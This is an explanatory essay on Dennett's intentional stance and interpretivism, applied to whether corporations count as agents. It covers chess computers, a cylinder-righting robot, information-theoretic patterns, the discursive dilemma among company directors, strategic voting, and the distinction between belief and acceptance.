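# The intentional stance and the responsibility of corporations and AI systems

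## What is the intentional stance, and when does it make something an agent?

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. Someone who adopts the stance assumes that the thing has certain beliefs and goals, works out what it would be rational for it to do given them, and expects it to do that. People apply the strategy to one another constantly, mostly without noticing. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named it in the early 1970s and later made the much stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts well enough really does have beliefs and goals. The general view behind this claim is interpretivism (or "interpretationism"), which holds that having beliefs and goals consists in being successfully interpretable as having them.

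Interpretivism does not require an agent to have a brain or consciousness, so it can apply beyond human beings. Several philosophers rely on it to argue that companies, universities and states are agents in their own right, distinct from their members, and the same reasoning seems to apply to some AI systems. This matters because morality and law give so much weight to belief and intention. A person who knowingly poisons a river is open to blame in a way that a person who does so purely by accident is not. If a company or a program can know and intend things, it may be open to blame too. But talk of its knowledge and intentions may only help to explain what it does. Which view is right depends in part on what successful use of the intentional stance establishes.

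### One machine, three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. One way is the physical stance. The player would take the machine's physical state, apply the laws of nature, and trace the input energy through the circuits until the printer struck the paper. This would work in principle, but the machine has too many physical variables for anyone to do it. The physical stance is most useful when something goes wrong, as when someone predicts that the computer won't answer because nobody has plugged it in.

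Someone taking the design stance ignores what the machine is made of and predicts its behaviour from what its parts are for. An opponent who has the program can follow its instructions to work out the machine's reply, provided that nothing malfunctions. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses an alarm clock as an everyday example. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, however, its design no longer helps, and only physics can be used to predict its behaviour.

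By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. The remaining way to predict a program's move was to take the intentional stance, which means asking which move would be the most rational, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the machine's information about the position. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine will work as its designers intended, but it also assumes that the design is good enough to find the best move. Its predictions can therefore fail when the program has a blind spot, as well as when a part fails. For Dennett the choice between the stances is a practical one. The same person can use the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

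### From beliefs and goals to a prediction

*True Believers* describes how to predict an object's behavior from the intentional stance. The interpreter decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the interpreter predicts that the object will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

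The intentional stance depends largely on what an entity ought to believe and want, and Dennett gives rules for working this out. The interpreter assumes that the entity believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Someone who watched another person load a gun knows that it is loaded, and it would take an extraordinary story to convince anyone otherwise. False beliefs also need a special explanation, one that consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool still has the true beliefs that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The interpreter then ascribes desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and for whatever the entity believes is a means to these. Finally, the interpreter starts by assuming that the entity draws every conclusion relevant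 to its situation, and lowers this estimate of its rationality if its performance warrants it.

If a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right, an interpreter ascribes to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, a desire to eat and a desire to avoid the cat, and predicts that it will go right. The interpreter doesn't need to know about the mouse's nervous system or its history in mazes. The prediction is coarse, since it leaves open which paw moves first. Predictions about people are coarse too. An interpreter can't predict a stock trader's exact orders, but may well be able to predict that she won't buy utilities today. In chess, the strategy typically narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Dennett regards this coarseness as a strength, because the prediction holds even when the details vary.

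When a prediction fails, interpreters usually assume they were wrong about the entity's information or goals (he can't have heard, or she must care more about money than she lets on) before they doubt its rationality. One might therefore suspect that the stance can never fail, because with enough adjustment any behaviour can be made to look rational. In Dennett's example, a lectern's staying still is rational if we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there.

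Dennett answers that ascribing these attitudes to the lectern gives nobody any new predictive power, because the interpreter already knew that it would do nothing and chose the attitudes to fit. He therefore defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance, which excludes the lectern. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), his later summary, adds that this holds of a system "whatever its innards".

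### The robot and the cylinders

Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) is among the best-known defences of the view that some organisations are agents, illustrate the test with a robot. Strohmaier (2019) retells the example in *Two theories of group agency*. The robot moves toward cylinders that are lying on their sides and sets them upright. An observer ascribes to it perceptual beliefs about which cylinders are lying down and a desire that cylinders stand upright. At this point the ascription only fits what the observer has already seen, so the observer tests it by toppling a cylinder. If the ascription is right, the robot will come to believe that this cylinder is lying down and will set it upright. The robot does set it upright, and the observer concludes that it is an agent with those beliefs and that desire.

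The toppling separates this case from the lectern, because the ascription might have failed. For a single regularity, the plain rule "it lifts fallen cylinders" predicts the same thing without any talk of belief. The ascription predicts more than the rule when the circumstances vary and the goal stays the same. If someone puts a barrier between the robot and a fallen cylinder, a desire for upright cylinders and a belief about where the cylinder lies predict that the robot will go around the barrier. The ascription also predicts that the robot will ignore a fallen cylinder hidden behind a box until it comes into view. The plain rule predicts neither. If the robot kept bumping against the barrier, that would count heavily against the ascription.

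The robot's electronics play almost no part in this. List and Pettit grant that a system's make-up may be indirect evidence of how it will perform, but on their account its performance determines which attitudes to ascribe to it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises a difficulty about the word "reliably". An interpretation can fit every situation observed so far and still fail in an unfamiliar one. It is more likely to carry over if it mirrors the actual causes of the behaviour, but that requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. So even someone who defines agency by behaviour alone may need to examine a system's inner workings to find out whether its behaviour will continue.

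### Fiction, constitution or evidence

Suppose that the robot passes every such test. Philosophers disagree about what this would show.

According to fictionalists, the ascription is a useful fiction. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and that making a better path more obvious can therefore protect a water pump. The advice is sound, though nobody thinks lightning wants anything. A fictionalist treats the robot's desire for upright cylinders the same way. Dennett's 1971 article is at least compatible with this reading. In it, he says that one can explain and predict an intentional system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but he declines to say that the system really has them. He adds that the calculation is the same for anyone who prefers to speak of stored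 information and goal-specifications.

Ten years later Dennett had abandoned this caution. He now argued that to be a true believer is just to be a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance. This is interpretivism proper, on which having beliefs and goals consists in being successfully predictable in this way. One objection is that the robot would then gain or lose beliefs depending on how clever its observer was. Dennett replies that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. Strohmaier incorporates this reply into his definition by appealing to an idealised interpreter, who has access to all the facts about an entity's behaviour and the capacity to process them. On this definition, an entity has certain attitudes if and only if such an interpreter would successfully predict its behaviour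 by ascribing them.

Dennett's main argument against treating beliefs as a mere convenience answers a challenge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The challenge involves Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything humans do from the motions of particles. They need not attribute beliefs to humans, just as engineers need not attribute them to thermostats. Nozick's question is whether human beliefs would then exist only in the eyes of less capable observers. In Dennett's reply, the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact movements of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, including those of other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that Martians who do not see this have missed something real, however good their physics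 is.

The argument shows that there is a regularity we can describe only in terms of beliefs and desires. It may not show that beliefs exist, since a fictionalist can accept the regularity and still regard belief as a device for summarising it. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. He reports in *Real Patterns* (1991) that one critic attacked the comparison because centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and another because they are obviously real. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, calls the position an instrumental realism, on which objective patterns make statements about beliefs true or false, although beliefs are not themselves part of the physical world. The difference between fictionalism and realism does not affect how we predict the robot, but it matters when someone wants to assert as a plain truth, perhaps in court, that a company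 knew something.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes a third position, which one might call evidential realism. List defines an intentional agent as an entity with representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and the capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. Successfully interpreting an entity as an agent is good evidence that it meets these conditions, but meeting them is what makes it an agent. This is a stronger realism than the one Strohmaier finds in List's joint book with Pettit.

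Interpretivism and List's view agree about the robot as described, but they differ about cases where the evidence might mislead. Suppose somebody opened the casing and found a radio receiver through which a hidden person was steering the machine. List could say that the robot had never been an agent and that the observer had drawn a reasonable but false conclusion. An interpretivist, who relies only on the behaviour, would need some other reason to stop calling the robot an agent. Critics have used cases much like this one as counterexamples to interpretivism. Functionalists, who identify a mental state with an internal state that has the right causal role, have argued most forcefully from such cases.

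### Davidson's stricter conditions

Present-day interpretivism descends from Dennett and another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, who set stricter conditions for having beliefs. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language. The interpreter hears the sentences and sees the circumstances, and has to work out both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, although each depends on the other. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the surroundings, and assigns meanings and beliefs accordingly. The interpreter needs this assumption because, unless most of a person's beliefs come out true, we can't say what the false ones are about. Dennett's rules similarly treat false beliefs as exceptions that need explaining.

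Davidson's other requirement has no counterpart in Dennett. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts. He held that to believe something, one must understand that one could be mistaken. That requires grasping the contrast between what is true and what someone merely believes, and he thought this contrast arises only where speakers interpret one another. The cylinder robot and the mouse both fail this requirement. The claim that belief requires understanding that one could be mistaken is the step most open to doubt, because it seems a mouse can be wrong about where the cheese is without having any notion of being wrong.

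Dennett gives language a more modest role than Davidson does. Language permits very specific ascriptions. Nobody could credit a creature with a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless it had said so. But having to put desires and beliefs into words also gives them a false precision, as when a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Dennett therefore warns against treating sentence-like beliefs as the model for all others. The disagreement matters for any entity that produces a lot of text. Dennett can treat the text as rich evidence of what the entity believes and wants, while Davidson would also ask whether it understands what others say to it.

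### Patterns that fade by degrees

If agency depends on successful prediction, we need to know how much success is enough. Dennett approached this question in *Real Patterns* with a picture of five black squares, made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. He had a program print the picture several times with different amounts of random noise. The squares are crisp at 1 per cent noise and invisible at 50 per cent.

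Dennett uses an idea from information theory to define exactly when such a pattern exists. Sending the picture to someone dot by dot always works and takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A sender who has noticed the squares can instead send the rule ("ten black, ten white, and so on") and the exceptions. By this definition, a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one can come up with that description.

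Claude Shannon's formula for information gives the average number of bits needed to specify the exceptions. If noise flips each of the 900 dots independently with probability *p*, that number is 900 × H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.01, H(*p*) is about 0.081 bits per dot, or about 73 bits for the whole picture. The description also needs a short statement of the rule.

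| Share of dots flipped | Dots flipped, on average | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

These figures assume the best possible code. Someone who listed the position of each wrong dot would need nearly ten bits per exception, and at 10 per cent noise would save almost nothing. This is why the definition does not depend on anyone's skill in coding. At 50 per cent noise, no code helps, and stating the rule makes the message slightly longer than the plain list. The saving shrinks steadily between the crisp picture and the random one, and the pattern does not suddenly vanish at any point.

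For agents, the ascribed beliefs and goals take the place of the rule, and the agent's lapses take the place of the wrong dots. Dennett connects the two cases through the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick. A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and every other cell is off. These rules are the grid's entire physics. Mathematicians have proved that one could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such cells, and such a computer can play chess. An observer could predict what it will do by applying these rules to trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who knew how to read the cells as chess positions could instead predict the next move by working out White's best one. This prediction can fail if the program plays badly or stray debris damages the machine,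 but it takes far less work.

An intentional description must not only compress a thing's behaviour but also do better than the other descriptions available. The lectern's behaviour compresses well ("it stays where it is"), but talk of its beliefs adds nothing to that description. Another problem is that, with a long enough key for translating dots into chess moves, one could find a game of chess in almost any noise. Tyler Millhouse, who has since written a book on the subject, *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), proposed a stricter criterion to deal with such problems. As the website Geometry Matters summarises it, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

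On Dennett's view, being an intentional system is a matter of degree. A thermostat barely qualifies. We can grant it half a dozen beliefs about whether the room is too cold and the boiler is on, but the same mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat at all. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it must be cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs unaltered, and fewer interpretations fit its states. It does not become a believer at any particular step. The cylinder robot is low on this scale and a human being is very high, and anyone who needs a cut-off has to choose one to suit some purpose, since the pattern does not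 supply it. List, by contrast, can say that an entity may clearly meet the three conditions, or clearly fail to, even where its behaviour leaves observers unsure.

### When two interpretations predict equally well

Patterns can also overlap. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using the rule for the black squares and accepts 33 per cent noise, while Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise and has an error rate of 5 per cent. By Shannon's formula, it takes 823 bits to specify the exceptions to Jones's rule and only 258 to specify the exceptions to Brown's. But Brown's rule is longer, and if it takes 565 more bits to state than Jones's, the two descriptions are equally long overall. Jones may prefer the simpler rule in any case, since it is quicker to use and still makes money. Dennett sees no reason to call only one of the two patterns real.

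Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires, but each simplifies it differently, so their predictions sometimes differ. Each man is right in some of these cases, and it may be that nothing in the record would help either of them improve. They might even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. If Brown predicts that she will and she does, Jones treats his own error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Some interpretations are simply bad, and their defenders have to explain failures with implausible stories, such as that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. But two interpretations might both be compact and reliable in the long run and still conflict over a crucial act, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then decide between them.

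Davidson accepts that more than one interpretation can fit, but he thinks this is harmless because the alternatives are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperatures. Dennett rejects the analogy because Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do, while switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes the forecast for tomorrow's weather.

Much more ordinary cases lead to the same result. Altner describes arranging a tennis game for noon, forgetting about it, and planning lunch for the same time. Did he intend to play at eleven, just before his tennis partner phoned about the game? Some philosophers hold that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, and on their view the question has no determinate answer. Others allow that a forgotten intention can survive, for example if the person has set an alarm as a reminder. The call surprised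 Altner, made him angry with himself and led him to drop the lunch plan. These reactions show that it still makes sense to treat him as a rational agent, but they do not settle what he intended before the call. If the intentions of one well-understood person can be indeterminate, those of a company may be indeterminate more often. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base blame on a company's intentions, because blame tends to depend on what the agent intended in the disputed act, and two otherwise successful interpretations may conflict about exactly that.

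### Explaining, blaming and paying

The word "responsible" blurs the differences between three practices that use such ascriptions or come close to doing so. Predictive attribution means ascribing an attitude to an entity to explain or predict what it does. Accountability means being properly open to demands for justification, to blame or to sanction for an act. Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of a harm, and it can exist without moral fault.

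Samsung's recall of its Galaxy Note 7 phone, within weeks of the launch, involved all three. Altner quotes the letter of apology that an executive, Gregory Lee, signed for three American newspapers, about a promise that "we" had failed to keep. An analyst who said that Samsung knew about the fault and wanted to save its reputation was making a predictive attribution, which could be used to forecast a recall. A customer who resented the company, or accepted the apology as the company's own, was treating it as accountable. The people who sued wanted to hold Samsung liable, not Lee. Altner also distinguishes accountability from responsibility for one's character, which people attribute when they call a firm ruthless without having any particular act in mind.

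Passing the test for an intentional system qualifies an entity for the first of these practices, but doesn't by itself qualify it for the others. Dennett said in 1971 that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of whether the machines have any place in the community of moral agents. List likewise separates intentional agency, which simple robots may have, from moral agency, which also requires the capacity to judge one's choices by norms and act on those judgements. Suppose the cylinder robot reaches for a fallen cylinder and breaks the finger of someone who was reaching for it too. The robot's belief that a cylinder lay there explains the movement, and its owner may well have to pay for the injury, but few people would expect an apology from the robot.

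## Why do interpretivists count some corporations as agents?

Journalists, historians and judges often say what an organisation knows or wants. Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, gives the example of Brown and Williamson, an American tobacco company. In 1994 a researcher who studied the harms of smoking received several thousand pages of the company's documents. He and his colleagues concluded that the company had known for more than thirty years that cigarettes are addictive, and had denied it throughout. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the official commission wrote that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew", and few readers ask whose knowledge this was.

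Interpretivists have a reason to take such sentences literally, provided that the ascriptions reliably predict what the organisation does.

### Tollefsen's argument

Deborah Tollefsen, a philosopher at the University of Memphis, set out the argument in *Organizations as true believers* (2002) and extended it in a book, *Groups as Agents* (2015). It has four steps:

1. People explain and predict what organisations do by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to them.
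2. The practice succeeds. Its predictions are reliable, and it reveals patterns that observers would otherwise miss.
3. Successful interpretation is all that having beliefs, desires and intentions requires.
4. So the organisations that people interpret successfully in this way really do have beliefs, desires and intentions, and are agents.

In one of her examples, fuel prices rise and an observer wonders what the Ford Motor Company will do. Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and it believes that people are less likely to buy them when fuel is expensive. The observer predicts that Ford will discount these vehicles. This is the same reasoning used to predict which way the mouse would run, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's name at Ford. In another example, a navy opens fire during a blockade. Its published rules of engagement allow it to fire on any ship it believes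 has hostile intent, so its belief about the ship, together with the rules, explains why it fired.

Tollefsen thinks interpretation works on such organisations because they have a rational point of view. Her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations*, describes this as a standpoint from which an agent deliberates, and which carries authority and responsibility. People who deliberate for an organisation take up its point of view instead of their own. A hospital manager who would personally prefer a bigger car park may still argue for a second scanner, because she is considering what the hospital has reason to do. The argument therefore covers only structured groups that have ways of making decisions and outlast changes in their membership. Tollefsen (2002) claims in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* that some of these groups are literally intentional agents.

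Step 3 is interpretivism itself, which *Groups as Agents* does not argue for. Ritchie notes in her 2016 review of the book that Tollefsen acknowledges this, but a reader who prefers another theory of mind may not be convinced. Ritchie also asks who the interpreter is. Tollefsen mostly describes ordinary people making sense of one another, and they make mistakes and disagree. Whether Ford believes that it should cut prices shouldn't depend on which analyst we ask. Ritchie takes this as evidence that interpretivists need an idealised interpreter, like the one in Strohmaier's definition. Tollefsen prefers interpretivism to functionalism because people ascribe attitudes without knowing what goes on inside an agent, though critics such as Strohmaier think that the inside matters too.

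### The indispensability argument

List defends the same conclusion about organisations without relying on step 3. His argument has two premises, which one can put as follows:

1. The best explanations of what certain organised collectives do have to treat those collectives as agents with beliefs and goals of their own.
2. If the best explanations of something cannot do without ascribing a property to it, that is good reason to accept that it has the property.

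The second premise is a general rule about science. Physicists accept that electrons have charge because every good explanation of how electrons behave includes charge. List applies the same standard to firms. This fits his evidential realism, on which the need to ascribe agency to a firm is evidence that the firm is an agent but does not make it one.

In *Group agency and social ontology*, List cautiously states the first premise, that good method in the social sciences "often" requires ascribing intentional states to groups. If an airline cuts its fares on one route a week after a competitor starts flying it, an economist would normally say that the airline expected to lose passengers and wanted to keep them. She could instead try to explain the cut by what each analyst and manager was thinking, but she rarely has that information, and many different combinations of staff and opinions would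 have led to the same cut. Dennett made a similar point when he noted that the stockbroker could place the same order in many ways.

Some collections of people do not need explaining in this way. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) imagines an accident in a town centre, where an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians leads to a stampede and people get hurt. Each pedestrian has beliefs and goals, but the crowd has none of its own. If someone closes a street, each pedestrian finds another route to their own destination, and ascribing a destination to the crowd would not help us predict anything more.

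Workers who walk out in protest are a harder case, because they do share an aim. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions means only that all or most industrial workers are. List accepts that Quinton may be right about such an amorphous group. The same would hold for strikers who simply stay at home, because they have no procedure for deciding what they think as a group or for changing course together when circumstances change. A trade union with a constitution and an executive that can call off the strike has a much stronger claim to be an agent, even if the strikers as a group are not one.

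Firms and states have the organisation that these crowds lack. A firm meets List's three conditions for intentional agency because its sales reports and forecasts represent how things are, its targets and budgets represent how it would like them to be, and its staff act on both. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the firm looks for another, much as the cylinder robot goes around a barrier. A state meets the same conditions through its ministries, budget and armed forces. But someone who agrees with Quinton could say that the firm's beliefs, like those of the workers, are just the beliefs of most of the people in it.

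### Three directors and a filter

According to Quinton's view, which philosophers call summativism, "the firm believes that its costs will rise" is shorthand for saying that all or most of the relevant members believe this. List and Pettit's main argument against such readings is based on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three directors have to decide whether their firm should install a filter at its factory. They agree that it should if, and only if, the factory's waste water is harming the river and the firm can afford a filter. Director A believes both. Director B believes that the water is harming the river but that the firm can't afford a filter. Director C believes that the firm can afford a filter but that the water is harmless.

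| | The water is harming the river | The firm can afford a filter | The firm should install a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. By two votes to one on each question, the board holds that the water is doing harm, that the firm can afford a filter, and that it should not install one. A firm that followed the majority on every question would have no coherent position to act on or to defend to a regulator.

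The board can avoid this by voting only on the two premises and letting the conclusion follow, which List and Pettit call the premise-based procedure. The firm then holds that it should install a filter, although two of its three directors think that it shouldn't. The board could instead vote only on the conclusion. The firm then wouldn't install a filter, but it would have no settled view about why not, since the vote doesn't show which premise to give up. Pettit favours a third option, in which the directors discuss the inconsistent result and change some of their votes until the firm's position is consistent.

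Under the premise-based procedure, "the firm believes that it should install a filter" can't be shorthand for "most of the directors believe this", because most of them believe the opposite. In a more extreme case, there is a third condition, that no cheaper remedy would work, and each director rejects a different one of the three. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so the firm concludes that it should install the filter, even though no director agrees.

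This argument is consistent with the firm's view coming entirely from its members. List and Pettit accept that a group is nothing more than its members and the way they are organised, and anyone who knew the directors' opinions on the premises and the rule for combining them could work out the firm's conclusion. The argument shows only that a firm can believe something that most of the people who run it do not. Some philosophers therefore identify a group's belief with a more complicated set of attitudes among its members, such as their joint acceptance of a position as the group's. Tollefsen objects that such accounts describe how a group's attitude comes about but do not explain why that arrangement of individual attitudes amounts to a belief. Interpretivists can at least answer that it does if treating it as a belief makes the group's conduct predictable.

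The dilemma also affects which companies count as agents. If one owner decides everything, the company's attitudes are the owner's, and on List and Pettit's account it is not an agent in its own right. But its behaviour might be just as predictable as that of the firm with three directors, so an interpretivist who looks only at behaviour will have difficulty telling the two apart.

### One false vote

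In *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), Moen uses the same voting procedures to argue against group agency. Directors can lie about what they believe. Director B doesn't want the firm to buy a filter, and she can see that it will buy one if the directors vote honestly. So she votes that the water is not harming the river, although she believes it is.

| | The water is harming the river | The firm can afford a filter | Result |
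|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | |
| Director B | No (she believes yes) | No | |
| Director C | No | Yes | |
| Firm | No | Yes | No filter |

B's one false vote has changed the decision and made it the firm's official view that its waste water is harmless, though two of its three directors privately disagree. If A votes honestly, the lie can't leave B worse off as far as the filter is concerned. However C votes, B's false vote will never bring about a filter that her honest vote would have prevented.

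Now suppose that tests of the river have made the harm obvious, but C has misread them. An interpreter who follows Dennett's rules expects the firm to believe that the harm exists, notes that it can afford a filter, and predicts that it will install one. This prediction is wrong, but someone who knew what B wanted could easily have predicted the result. Moen compares the group in such a case to a broken machine, where all we can do is examine the parts. He argues that if the reason for positing group agency is that it helps us predict, it is redundant.

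Moen's own example is less convincing than the filter, where the lie decides the outcome. Three members of a political party all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two of them deny that the party should therefore support policies to reduce emissions. These two vote against the scientific claim as well. But they already have a majority against the step from the science to the policies, so honest votes would have blocked the policies anyway. At most, their lie protects them in case somebody else changes sides.

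List and Pettit were aware of this problem, and they want organisations to be "incentive compatible" with truthfulness, meaning that no member can get a result they prefer by voting falsely. Two conditions together guarantee this. The group's view on each proposition must depend only on the votes about that proposition, and extra support for a proposition must never turn the group against it. The board fails the first condition, because votes about the river affect the decision about the filter. But this matters only to directors who care about the filter. If B mainly wanted the firm to be right about the river and its finances, a false vote would defeat her purpose. List and Pettit therefore suggest encouraging members to care more about the reasons and less about the outcome, perhaps in a culture where people earn esteem by thinking as part of a "we". Moen replies that this is an idealisation,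 and that nobody knows how to bring it about reliably. He seems right, and List and Pettit themselves say their theory should work for real people who vote strategically when it suits them.

A better reply is that the vote may not express what the firm believes. Moen assumes we have no good reason to think that a group's judgement might differ from its sincere belief. But Brown and Williamson's official position was that its products were not addictive, and the documents led researchers to ascribe the opposite belief to it, because that belief made better sense of what it did. Similarly, if the firm with the dirty river sets money aside for a clean-up and avoids drawing its own water downstream of the factory, an interpreter will conclude that it knows about the harm and is hiding it. If it behaves as though the water were safe, the interpreter will ascribe a false belief, perhaps a convenient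 one, and can predict that the firm will contest any claim for damages. In both cases the firm can still be interpreted, even though the false vote makes the first prediction fail.

People also deny inconvenient facts. Moen considers Linda, who rejects the evidence on global warming because she wants to keep consuming as she does. He argues that she differs from the party because she contains no smaller agents with strategies of their own. This is true, but it concerns how the false belief arose, and it isn't clear why someone who judges by behaviour should care. Interpretivists do have to care how often such distortions occur. Moen claims only that the intentional stance works less reliably on groups than on individuals. Dennett treats being an intentional system as a matter of degree, so on his view this might make companies weaker examples of agents than people are, without disqualifying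 them.

### The driver and the car

Other critics grant interpretivism for the sake of argument and reject step 2 of Tollefsen's argument. They agree that the predictions about Ford come true, but deny that these are really interpretations of Ford. A motorist can usually predict that the car in front will stop at red lights, start again when they turn green, and slow down in heavy traffic. Nobody infers that the car has beliefs, because the motorist is really predicting the driver's behaviour. These critics propose that, in general, if one system is responsible for what a distinct system does, an observer who predicts the second is really interpreting the first. Ford's executives decide on its prices, and senior officers decide when the navy fires. On this view, the observer has therefore found beliefs only in the executives and officers.

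The comparison fits a company with a single owner very well, but it fits the three directors badly, because an observer who treated the majority of the board as the driver would predict that the firm won't install a filter, when under honest voting it does. The word "distinct" is also a problem. A driver can get out and leave the car behind, whereas the directors, acting together under the firm's rules, are part of the firm. If a system couldn't be an agent because some of its parts were responsible for its behaviour, people wouldn't be agents either, since their brains are responsible for theirs.

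The critics' second objection is that ascribing beliefs to a company may add no more predictive power than ascribing them to the lectern. If we know what Ford's executives believe and want, we can already predict the discount, so ascribing the same attitudes to Ford seems superfluous. Even the result of the directors' vote follows from what each director thinks and the voting rule.

This objection assumes that observers learn about the executives first, but they often learn about the company first. An analyst who has never met Ford's head of pricing can predict that he will approve a discount by ascribing to Ford a reason to offer one, and would predict the same of his successor. The objection is stronger for small organisations whose members the observer knows well. A colleague of the three directors may learn nothing new by treating the firm as an agent, while an outsider may have no other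 way to predict what it will do. An interpretivist can accept this, just as Dennett accepted that the Martians do not need the intentional stance.

### Believing and accepting

Other critics agree that organisations have attitudes but deny that these are beliefs. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, calls these critics "rejectionists" and their opponents "believers". Rejectionists think that what we call a group's beliefs are acceptances. To accept a claim is to adopt it as a basis for reasoning or action, whether or not one believes it. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while privately thinking that he is guilty.

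Rejectionists give several reasons for placing companies on the lawyer's side of this distinction. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, and companies don't feel anything. Others argue that belief responds only to evidence, while groups often settle on a view because it suits their goals. People also can't simply decide to believe something, such as that it is raining, whereas a board can apparently decide the company's view by a show of hands.

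The last of these reasons overstates how much control a board has. If the three directors vote honestly under the premise-based procedure, the conclusion about the filter follows whether they like it or not. A company that voted to regard its warehouse as full when it was empty would soon have to drop that view, because it couldn't fill any orders. The argument from feeling is harder to answer. An interpretivist will say that belief doesn't require feeling, but this only restates interpretivism, so it gives someone who finds Cohen's account plausible no reason to reject that account.

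Rejectionists can also object that the interpretivist's test relies on behaviour, which doesn't seem to distinguish belief from acceptance. If a man who wants to go to the bank turns left, his turning fits equally well with his believing that the bank is on the left and with his merely accepting it. The success of an interpretation might therefore show only that a group either believes or accepts something. Tollefsen has answered that accepting a claim involves believing it at least to some degree. This is difficult to reconcile with the case of the lawyer, who may not believe in her client's innocence at all.

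To tell belief from acceptance, interpretivists would do better to look at more behaviour. The lawyer acts as if her client is innocent in court, but she would not lend him her house keys. Acceptance tends to guide action only in the setting that calls for it, while belief guides action everywhere. The same test applies to companies. A drug manufacturer that calls a medicine safe in its advertising, but tells its own staff not to take it, merely accepts that the medicine is safe for the purpose of selling it. If the company instead stakes its research budget on the medicine's safety and sees no need to insure against claims, "belief" is the more natural word. Some of companies' official positions would fail this test. But even if rejectionists are right that companies' states should not be called beliefs, companies still have states that represent the world and guide action, which is all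 that List's definition of an agent requires by way of belief.

### Roles in place of a corporate mind

Kirk Ludwig, an American philosopher of action, offers an account of corporate talk that would make these questions less pressing. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) starts from the observation that a corporation seems to keep its own goals even as the people in it change. Ludwig explains this by the roles those people occupy. A role is a kind of status function, a function that something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that function. A banknote, for example, can buy lunch because people accept it as money. Unlike a banknote, a person in a role performs its function partly by acting intentionally in that role. When a treasurer signs a contract, her signature binds the company because people accept that a treasurer's signature does so, but she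 is the only agent who has signed.

Ludwig's view is more sophisticated than Quinton's, and the discursive dilemma does not refute it. Ludwig can say that three people voted as directors, that a rule which they and others accept turned their votes into an instruction, and that an engineer, in her own role, carried it out. This does not require most of the directors to want the filter. "The firm decided to install a filter" sums up these events without referring to any further mind. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, also sets an account based on individuals against List and Pettit's, drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research into how people come to coordinate their intentions.

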